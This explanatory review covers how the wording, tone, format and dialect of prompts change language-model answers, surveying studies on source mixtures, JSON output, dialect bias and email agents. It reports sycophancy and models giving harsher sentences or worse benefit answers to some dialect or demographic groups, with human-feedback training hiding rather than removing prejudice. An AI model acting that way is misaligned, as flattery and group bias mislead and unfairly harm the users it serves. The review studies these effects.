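# How tone, register, framing and analogy change what language models say

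## Why the wording of a prompt changes what a language model says

A large language model is a computer program that takes a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a half-finished document, and produces the text that follows. That text depends on both what the prompt asks and how it is worded. The same question can be polite or curt, which is a difference of tone (the attitude a text expresses towards its reader). It can be written in formal prose or chat slang, which is a difference of register (the variety of language that fits a setting). It can also present the same facts in a different way, which is a difference of framing. Any of these differences can change the reply because of how the model works.

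### How a model arrives at an answer

The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt form the model's output distribution for that prompt.

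A language model processes a question and its wording together. "Please", a misspelling, a bullet point and the name of a drug all enter the calculation in the same way, and each can shift the probabilities of what follows. We should therefore expect wording to have some effect, but it is harder to explain why the effect goes in one direction rather than another.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and the more likely token's probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Temperature therefore affects measurements of the effect of style. At temperature 0, a change of wording that lowers the probability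 of one of two possible answers from 95% to 60% doesn't change the output, but a change from 51% to 49% does. At higher temperatures, two runs of the same prompt can give different answers.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples (here, good replies), and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. In use, the assistant often also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's words. To get from the prompt to probabilities for the next token, the network computes internal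 numbers called activations. Researchers can read these to find out what information about the prompt the network carries, or alter them to steer the output.

### Style as evidence about the source

The training text of a base model comes from textbooks, forums, news sites, fiction and much else, usually with no label to say which is which. A model that predicts the next word well has to pick up from the text itself what kind of text it is. One widely used account of prompting starts from here. A prompt's style is evidence about the kind of document or speaker at hand, and the model's answer is a blend of what the possible sources would say, with each source weighted by how well it fits the prompt:

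p(answer | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, z)

Here z runs over the possible sources. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(z | prompt) is proportional to p(z) times p(prompt | z), where p(z) is how common the source is and p(prompt | z) is how likely that source is to produce a prompt worded like this one. Style affects the weight mainly through p(prompt | z).

The formula comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the opening "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the examples identify a hidden "concept", in this case something like the biographical article, which tends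 to go from name to nationality to occupation. They studied idealised training text in which each document is generated by drawing a concept at random and then producing words with a hidden Markov model, a simple random process whose transition probabilities depend on the concept. They proved that, for a model that fits this text perfectly, the weight of every wrong concept approaches zero as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the right concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between examples. The odds against a wrong concept grow roughly exponentially with the number of examples.

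They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, with five concepts in the mixture. In-context learning appeared, and it disappeared when the training text held only one concept, when its transitions were random, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the mixture. This is good evidence that the mixture does the work, at least in miniature. But a concept in these experiments is a task or a type of document, and the step from there to style is an extension by others. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write down the same formula with z as the hidden state of a speaker: emotions, beliefs, goals. They point out that next-token training pulls a model's distribution towards that of its training text, so that, in the ideal case of unlimited and representative data, a base model inherits the whole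 mixture of speakers who wrote it. (The persona selection model applies a related idea to the characters that assistants play.)

An example with invented numbers shows how style could then affect accuracy. Suppose that answers to some question come from only two sources, a textbook that is right 90% of the time and a forum that is right 60% of the time. If a neutral prompt makes the two equally likely, the model is right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of the time. If the user instead asks in slang that is four times as likely to appear in the forum as in the textbook, the odds of textbook to forum go from 1:1 to 1:4. The textbook's share falls to 20%, and accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would make the odds 1:16 and the accuracy about 62%. Accuracy cannot fall below the forum's 60%, no matter how much slang the user adds, and the slang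 would not affect accuracy if both sources were right equally often.

### What supports the account and what disputes it

The formula is mathematically true, because one can split any distribution this way. The empirical claim is that real models' outputs shift as though the networks had inferred a source from the prompt and weighted their answers accordingly.

In the most direct test, reported in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on web pages and, for the first 90% of training, put the source site's address in front of each page. They then put different addresses in front of the same test questions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model got 54.7% right with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 60.9% with that of Fact Monster,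 a trivia site. The test has about 1,000 questions, so the small drop for 4chan could be chance, but the 7.3-point gap between the two sites is hard to attribute to chance. A cue about the source therefore changed how often the model was right.

In the same study, adding suitable addresses to the test questions raised the average over ten tests only from 55.7% to 55.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way, without addresses in front of the pages. A cue shifts accuracy only if training has tied it to differences in accuracy. Wikipedia's address did, however, reduce the toxicity of this model's free text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, found that models trained with such labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but did about as well when the prompt was long. Fine-tuning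 can also teach a model which sources are reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two named news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the fine-tuned models learned to give the answers of whichever source the rest of the training data had supported more often.

The evidence is less direct for ordinary prompts, which carry no site address. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, which lets a model group them into a "truthful persona". They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, as it processed a question and before it produced an answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, above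 chance but far from reliable. When they fine-tuned the model on truthful answers, its share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered that share to about 10%, and the same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions did not improve it.

That pattern is better explained by the model switching between kinds of speaker than by it learning new facts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possibility: many questions in their test set rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, and a model could learn to answer that way. In a second experiment that bears on this question, they trained small networks on arithmetic from several invented authors, some mostly right and some mostly wrong about what each symbol meant. Truthfulness was easier to predict from the networks' activations when the reliable authors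 were reliable about every symbol than when each author was right about different symbols and no common group existed.

The main dispute is over how Bayesian the behaviour is. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later theoretical and experimental papers that support the interpretation of Xie and colleagues. Falck, Wang and Holmes challenged it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if a model has seen fifty results of a trial and generates some further results of its own before predicting the next, its prediction should stay the same on average, because it has received no new information. In three synthetic tasks, with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found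 settings in which the predictions drifted as the model generated more results, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Later tests weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and computed the exact probabilities of the options at each step. In their example with Llama 3.1, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, which they call a necessary but not a sufficient sign of coherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models evidence step by step and compared their updated probabilities with the correct ones. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but recent models that reason at length before answering, and that can run code, came close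 to following it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula to a model's behaviour as they varied both the examples in the prompt and the activations. The formula's predictions for held-out cases correlated at 0.98 with what the model did. This close fit shows that the formula describes the behaviour well, but it does not show that the network carries out the calculation.

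To explain the effects of style, the account only needs a source's weight to increase when the prompt resembles that source, and the experiments with addresses and truthful answers support this. It doesn't need exact Bayesian updating, but the failures that Falck and colleagues and Filbry and colleagues report are a reason not to use the formula to calculate the size of an effect.

### What post-training does to the link

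The account applies most naturally to base models, but most people use assistants. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model a single consistent voice, so its personality depends little on the prompt. In the invented example, suppose post-training raised the textbook's starting share from 50% to 95%. Accuracy would then fall from 88.5% before the slang to about 84.8% after it, a drop of 3.7 points, compared with 9 points for the even mixture.

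Several measurements show that post-training moves a model away from the mixture. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models became worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far a model's answers lay from a distribution it was supposed to sample from, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance was 0.236 for the base model and grew with each stage of post-training to 0.442. Even the base models in that study sampled poorly. Assistants may also be less responsive to the marks of a source. In *Represented but misread* (2026), judgements about who had written a text became less sensitive after post-training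 in 14 of 18 comparisons, though the change was not uniform.

Post-training does not always make assistants less sensitive to wording. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models before and after post-training and measured how much an answer shifted when the prompt described a different kind of person. The average shift after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, so post-training greatly strengthened the effect in some models. The change also varied by attribute. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning amplified the persona's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. These prompts state the persona openly, and personas implied by slang or spelling may have different effects. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

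Post-training adds other ways for wording to change an answer, which the mixture of sources does not describe. An assistant has learned to follow instructions, and Kang and colleagues note that it reacts more strongly to particular words that read like instructions, whether or not the user meant them that way. They also consider sycophancy a direct result of post-training. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A user's confident tone could therefore change an answer because training rewarded agreement, even if the tone was no evidence of where the text came from.

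### Manner, choice of answer and correctness

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer in three ways, which studies of prompt style often don't distinguish. If a model replies "Canberra" to one wording of a question about the capital of Australia and "That would be Canberra!" to another, only the manner has changed. If it recommends *Middlemarch* to one reader who asks for a good novel and *Dune* to another, its choice among valid answers has changed. If it names Sydney as the capital, the answer has gone from right to wrong. On the mixture account, which of these changes occurs depends on how the sources differ. Textbooks and forums nearly always differ in manner and often in what they would recommend, but they hardly differ in accuracy on an easy factual question.

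In a small study, *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote 15 questions by hand in nine styles, including polite, aggressive, conversational and full of jargon, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions were matters of opinion or value. For one question, the model had to rank six societal values, such as safety, equality and individual freedom. When the wording was aggressive, it gave a different order and dropped all the explanations. With jargon, it put a different value first and used academic vocabulary, and with polite wording it gave several possible priorities instead of one list. The wording affected both what the model chose and how it presented the choice. The question did not test correctness, since no ranking of these values is the right one.

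Sotic and Kamps then used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades model answers, to score from 0 to 5 how close each reply was in meaning to the reply to the original question. The averages ran from 3.11 for the jargon style to 3.67 for prompts that assigned a role. These scores don't show whether a reply kept the original ranking but dropped the reasons, or changed the ranking but gave the same kind of reasons. They are even less informative about errors. Sotic and Kamps also caution that the same model wrote and graded the answers, and that middling scores may reflect its uncertainty more than real differences.

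Conversely, a change in manner can be mistaken for a change in substance. An automatic marking scheme may reject a correct answer because its layout is unexpected, which lowers the model's measured accuracy. When people or LLM judges choose the better of two answers, they may prefer one for its pleasing layout rather than its content, so some public rankings use a regression to adjust for length and formatting.

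### Testing style by paired rewriting

Experimenters usually isolate the effect of style by paired rewriting. They take a set of questions, rewrite each in another style while keeping its content, and compare the results question by question. Because each question is compared with its own rewrite, its difficulty cancels out. If the model's probabilities are accessible, experimenters can compare those instead of sampled answers. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used two prompts that differ in exactly one attribute and measured how much the log odds of answer A over answer B differed between them. This measure detects shifts too small to change the answer.

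The design fails if the rewrite alters the content, which is easy to do by accident. For example, rewriting "Which is more important, honesty or politeness?" as "In your opinion, should one put politeness before honesty?" turns it into a request for a personal opinion that mentions only one order of priority. Sotic and Kamps checked their rewrites with GPT-4.1, which gave the aggressive versions a perfect 5.00 for sameness of meaning and the jargon versions only 4.28. The jargon prompts also produced some of the most divergent replies, perhaps partly because they asked something slightly different. Two of the nine styles told the model to answer either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately, so they changed its instructions as well as the style.

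A less visible trouble concerns the number of questions. Because sampling is random, an experimenter needs repeated runs to learn how much replies vary when nothing has changed. Sotic and Kamps report no score for the original prompt asked a second time, so it is impossible to say how much of the distance from a perfect 5 is due to style. But repeated runs do not add questions. With Q questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average effect is roughly

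σ_q² / Q + σ_r² / (Q × R)

where σ_q is how much the true effect differs from question to question and σ_r is the noise of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. Take 15 questions, with a σ_q of 10 percentage points and a σ_r of 30. One run of each gives a standard error of about 8 points, a hundred runs give 2.7, and no number of runs will bring it below 2.6. A researcher who treats the 1,500 answers as 1,500 independent cases would claim a precision of about 0.8. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole questions when they compute their intervals, and they test their predictions on 45 newly written questions.

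Testing more prompt styles also makes false positives more likely. If nine styles have no effect and an experimenter tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 37%, assuming independent tests. Testing all nine on each of five models raises that chance to about 90%. Correcting for the number of tests can change the results considerably. Zhou and colleagues tested whether post-training changes persona effects unevenly or scales them all by the same factor. Their raw estimates supported uneven change in six of seven pairs of models. After they corrected for making seven comparisons and for uncertainty in the fit, the result held in two pairs.

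## Requested formats, register and dialect

Programs that use a language model often ask it to reply in a format that software can read, such as JSON, which pairs each value with a label, as in {"word": "oak"}. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, found that asking for JSON changed which answer the models gave to questions with many equally good answers, even though the questions themselves stayed the same.

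### How Parikh measured unusual answers

The 31 prompts come from a companion survey, Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026). Thirty of them ask for a member of a category ("Name a tree", "Name a cheese"), and the last is "Pick a word". Each of 44 models answered every prompt four times, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. In plain chat, the prompt ended with "Reply with one word only." The JSON condition replaced that sentence with a request for JSON with a slot labelled "word", so the paired prompts differed only in the requested format. A program then extracted the word from its wrapper and counted exact matches. No answer to these prompts is wrong, so the results only show which valid answers the models chose.

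Parikh scored the answers by answer-choice surprisal. Surprisal is how unlikely an answer is, in bits: minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Here the probability comes from the answers that all the other models gave to the same prompt in the same format:

s(a) = −log₂ [(n_a + 1) / (N + V)]

In this formula, n_a is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers, including those of the model under test. The added 1 keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer.

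Suppose the other 43 models give 172 answers to "Name a tree", of which 160 are oak, 8 are maple and 4 are pine. The model under test answers oak twice, maple once and baobab once. Adding one to the count for each of the four different answers makes the denominator 176. Each oak scores −log₂(161/176) = 0.13 bits, maple scores −log₂(9/176) = 4.29 and baobab scores −log₂(1/176) = 7.46. The average is 3.0 bits, whereas a model that always answered oak would score about 0.1. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to all the prompts, and each additional bit means its answers are typically half as common among the other models.

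### From plain chat to JSON

The average score of the 44 models fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON. This modest drop means that a typical answer's share among the other models (as a geometric mean) rose from about 29% to about 33%. The change was much larger for "Pick a word", where *serendipity* rose from 41% of the replies in chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

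The fall also varied across models. DeepSeek V3.2, the most unusual of the major laboratories' models, fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while Claude Sonnet 5, which already gave common answers, fell by only 0.05. After a correction for multiple tests, six of the 44 models had changed significantly, all towards the common answers. Extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement, but Parikh estimated that this would lower DeepSeek's score by only about 0.05 bits.

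Asking for JSON mostly strengthened preferences the models already had. The most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON in 28 of the 31 categories, and fewer than 4% of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in chat. In the other three categories, no answer had dominated in chat. For insects, for example, the most common answer was ant in chat (43%) and butterfly in JSON (60%).

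The overall trend towards common answers in JSON is a poor guide to what one model will do on one question. Parikh selected 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given something other than the most common answer, and sampled each 20 more times in chat and 20 more in JSON. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them (53%), often by restoring the most common answer. But it sometimes moved a model towards a less common one. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, named cerulean as a colour in 0% of its chat replies and 100% of its JSON replies, although blue remained the most common colour overall. Models also responded differently to the same change of format. When asked for a fruit in chat, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both answered mango. In JSON, Terra switched to apple in all 20 runs, while Fable kept to mango in 19 of 20.

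Thirteen models scored higher in JSON, but a model's score can rise even if its answers don't change. The score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose by 0.56 bits, although its answers shifted less than a typical model's. Its answers became rarer by comparison because the other models had converged on the common ones.

### What the other formats rule out

Parikh repeated the experiment with three other data formats (XML, YAML and CSV) and with a request to put the answer in square brackets, which are a wrapper but not a data format. The table reports changes only for models that produced the format correctly at least 90% of the time.

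| Requested format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | Share of *serendipity* in "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The falls for JSON and XML and the rise for brackets are statistically significant, but the changes for YAML and CSV are not. The result for brackets shows that a wrapper alone does not make answers more common. The slot's label does not explain the result either, because all four data formats used "word" and only two had a reliable effect.

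A large drop in temperature is probably not the cause. A provider might lower the temperature without saying so when a request looks like structured output, which would make each model repeat itself more. But the number of different answers per sample fell only from 0.42 in chat to 0.39 in JSON. With four samples per prompt, this check is coarse and could miss a small drop.

Parikh also tested whether the decoder, the software that picks each token, was the cause. Some services can enforce JSON by blocking every token that would break the format. On the 36 models that supported this, the average was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the service also enforced it. The request alone therefore accounted for 0.23 of the 0.26-bit fall.

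The remaining explanation is the models' training. Parikh attributes the effect mostly to post-training for tool use, because assistants learn to call tools and return structured answers in JSON and XML. But every data format made *serendipity* more common, including YAML and CSV, which suggests that the original training text also contributed. On the mixture account, a request for a data record is evidence that the answer comes from a data file, and entries in data files may be more conventional than remarks in a conversation.

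Parikh saw only the models' replies, not their training, so the study cannot separate these two explanations. Running the same prompts on an open model before and after tool-use training would test them more directly. Parikh also used only one wording for each format, and that wording replaced the instruction to reply with one word. All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to hosts that do not all apply the requested temperature. The paper is a single-author preprint, and two of the models studied, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, helped to run the study, build the analysis and draft the text. The code and replies are public, so other researchers can check them.

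The October 2026 version of Parikh's census covers 105 models and 96 prompts, all in plain chat. *Serendipity* made up 46% of the replies to "Pick a word", and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. In three open training pipelines, fine-tuning on example replies moved models towards the common answers more than any other single step. This is some further evidence about where common answers come from in general, but it does not show at which stage the effect of JSON arises.

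Plain chat is also a format that affects answers. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, oak still led among trees, with 95% of answers, compared with 94% when the instruction was included. Among painters, however, Picasso led with 59% with the instruction and Vincent van Gogh led without it, presumably because "Picasso" is the more natural single word. Chat messages also reach an assistant inside a template that marks who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these templates made a model's answers to open-ended prompts more alike, and that a high temperature did not undo the effect.

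### Formatting and accuracy

Earlier work on formatting mostly concerned whether answers were correct. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared different layouts of the same prompts on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. Accuracy depended on the layout in the models of that time, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. It varied even more under stricter scoring, which required an exact match at the start of the output.

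Researchers have also disagreed about whether a requested output format makes models reason worse. Parikh recounts that Tam and colleagues reported such a loss in 2024, and that Kurt blamed it on their prompts and their method of extracting answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D’Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requiring JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially reduced the reasoning and writing performance of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Most of the loss in accuracy appeared as soon as the prompt asked for the format, before any constraint on the decoder. Parikh's enforced condition suggests a similar pattern in how models choose among valid answers. Lee and colleagues recommend that a model work in free text first, then convert the result to the required format.

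### The user's own way of writing

A user who writes in a regional dialect or casual slang usually isn't trying to get a different answer. The best-known evidence that dialect matters anyway is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues. They adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people are given the same content in two language varieties and judge the speaker of each. When language models read tweets by a criminal defendant, they proposed harsher sentences for speakers of African American English than for speakers of Standard American English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues also found that training on human feedback concealed the prejudice without removing it. Kantharuban and colleagues (2024), however, found no significant effect of the same two varieties on recommendations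 of universities and places to live.

The dialect text in these experiments is often artificial. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They put each conversation in front of a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. The questions were worded the same way for every user and covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, with about 100 to 130 questions on each subject. Two models answered, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), and the researchers compared the probability of "yes" or the recommended salary between groups of users.

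In some subjects, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. At the significance threshold used, chance alone would produce a difference on about 5% of questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although gender had no bearing on eligibility. Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor. On political questions, older users were more likely to get the answer that fits a conservative view.

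The differences were small, however. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400 a year. For the yes-or-no questions, the charted effects of gender and ethnicity reach about 0.1 in log odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. With thousands of conversations, even a shift that small can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where answers are easiest to change.

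The study also does not isolate the effect of style, because different people talked about different things and some may have stated their age or religion outright. The researchers controlled for the broad type of conversation but did not analyse which features of it the models responded to. The results show that what a user has already written can affect a later, unrelated factual answer, but not how much of this effect is due to the way the user wrote.

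The effect on correctness is also hard to judge from these figures, because Kearney and colleagues tested whether answers were consistent across users, not whether they were right. Each benefit appears in two questions, one for a user who qualifies and one for a user who does not. A model that starts answering "not eligible" more often will make more mistakes for users who qualify and fewer for those who do not.

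### Requests to an email assistant

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to an email assistant without changing their content and measured whether it completed them. They used ten styles and four varieties of English. A language model produced the style rewrites, and checks rejected any that changed a number, a name or the information requested. To test these checks, two of the researchers separately labelled whether each of 120 rewrites kept the original intent, and they agreed on all of them.

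They used three sets of tasks. In EnronQA, the system finds the relevant message in an archive and answers a question about it. In ToolTalk and WorkBench, it acts as an agent, a model that calls software tools to carry out a task such as sending or deleting a message. The first row of the table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the original requests, and the rows below give the change from that score in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple tests.

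| Wording of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score, %) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
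| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Casual wording made no significant difference on any of the tasks, but formal wording considerably worsened performance in both agent settings. A more formal register therefore does not always get better work out of a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the explicitness of the request matters more. An indirect request only hints at what the user wants ("I can't remember when the meeting is"). A formal request often moves the important verb into a subordinate clause, so that "Delete the message" becomes "I should be grateful if you would delete the message". Their grammatical analysis supports this explanation, but they did not test it by varying explicitness within the formal style.

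The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by about 11 percentage points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones, with no significant change in the rate of incorrect actions. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. Not acting on an indirect request may sometimes be reasonable caution, because a hint is not always an instruction.

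Verbose requests failed for a different reason, at least with BM25, an older search method that matches words. When the request contained padding, BM25 put the right email among its top five results 28 points less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. With SPLADE, a search method that uses a neural network, padding hardly affected the search and accuracy fell by only 3 points. Indirect and dialect requests lowered accuracy more than they lowered search success, so part of the drop in accuracy arose after the system had found the email.

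Chen and colleagues produced the dialect requests with a rule-based program that inserted documented grammatical features at the highest attested density. They describe this as a deliberate worst case, not an estimate of how people write. The table leaves out some conditions, and there were 42 comparisons in all. The ToolTalk results for indirect and formal wording would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons, but most of the dialect results, taken individually, probably would not. The twelve dialect results are better evidence when taken together, because none is positive.

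The effects also varied by model. Indirect wording lowered the scores of all three models tested on EnronQA and ToolTalk. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's ToolTalk score by 16.7 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, which was not significant.

### Do models answer in the user's variety?

People often speak more like the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. A base model might do the same, because it continues text in the style it finds. Kou and colleagues tested this at successive stages of training in ten open models. They wrote 287 requests and put each into Standard American English, informal and formal versions of it, and six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English). They counted the features of each variety in the replies, ignoring any phrase the model had copied from the request.

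Their convergence ratio compares the difference between replies with the difference between requests. Suppose dialect features fill 60% of the places where they could occur in the dialect requests and 10% in the standard versions, compared with 15% and 10% in the corresponding replies. The ratio is (15 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.1. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the replies do not differ. For spelling and Singlish features, which have few places to occur in a reply, they counted features per 100 words instead.

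In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.058 after preference training. Preference training uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable. It lowered convergence on informal language in all ten models, and on British spelling in nine. Formal requests were an exception, as replies to them remained somewhat more formal. African American English had little effect on replies even in the base model, where the ratio was 0.022 when it simply continued the user's text, and the ratio was near zero after fine-tuning.

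The loss at the fine-tuning stage is less certain, because the researchers had to prompt base models differently from assistants. The base version of this OLMo model had a ratio of 0.413 for informal language when the request came in the assistant's chat template, and 0.023 when it came as a written transcript. Of the six models that the researchers tested in every layout, only three showed convergence on British spelling that fell from the base stage to the fine-tuned stage in all layouts.

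Assistants reply in Standard English by default but can still write in these varieties. When the prompt asked for African American English, the same OLMo model after preference training used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text. The default is also stronger for some varieties than for others. Five commercial chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, hardly matched African American English, but their ratios for Nigerian Pidgin ranged from 0.116 to 0.502.

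Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main runs, and several failed. They expected the gap between matching prestigious forms, such as British spelling, and matching stigmatised dialects to grow during preference training. It shrank in all ten models, because the models largely stopped matching anything. They expected trained assistants to match informal Standard English clearly more than stigmatised dialects, but matching ended up close to zero for both. They also expected replies to dialect users to be more formal than replies to equally informal users of Standard English. This was true in 2 of 24 comparisons after fine-tuning, and after preference training the replies were less formal in 19 of 24. Their prediction that assistants could produce most dialect features on request held only in part. They never ran a planned comparison with measures of dialect prejudice.

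The paper's main positive claim is that preference training treats varieties of English differently even though the replies look alike. For each request, the researchers took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how training had changed the probability of each. After adjusting for the replies' length and their probability before training, they found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. But they added this test after registering their plan. The registered analysis gave a clear result in only two of the ten models, and its pooled estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The test also compares spelling in the first two varieties with grammar and vocabulary in the other two, so it cannot show that prestige causes the difference.

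They also tried to change the default by retraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with extra preference pairs in which the preferred reply matched the user's dialect, because fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data they examined contained detectable dialect. Convergence did not change at any of the registered amounts, up to 20,000 pairs, although they had predicted that it would rise steadily with the number of pairs. It rose only at 60,000 pairs, an amount they added later, and the model then also used dialect features in replies to users of Standard English. A revised set of pairs, which also penalised too much dialect and dialect that the user had not used, raised the ratio by 0.173 without detectably increasing dialect in replies to those users. It still failed three of its five registered criteria, partly because the model kept using some dialect after an explicit request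 for Standard English. On Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.017.

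## Polite, rude and emotional prompts

A user can be polite, rude, sarcastic or anxious in any register or dialect. Most experiments on tone put a courteous sentence or an insult in front of a multiple-choice question without changing the question. Each question has one right answer, so these experiments measure correctness directly. Their results conflict, partly because some used too few questions.

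### The early finding that rudeness hurts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese and had native speakers rank them. Their English questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. The chat version of Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-4 hardly changed, going from 75.8% to 76.5%.

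Most of the drop came between the second-rudest level, where Llama 2 still scored 51.3% and GPT-3.5 57.1%, and the rudest. Each level had only one wording, and the rudest called the model a "scumbag", so the results may reflect that sentence more than rudeness in general. Refusals may also account for some of the lost marks. In a separate sentiment-classification task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often refused to answer the rudest prompt. If they also refused exam questions, each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

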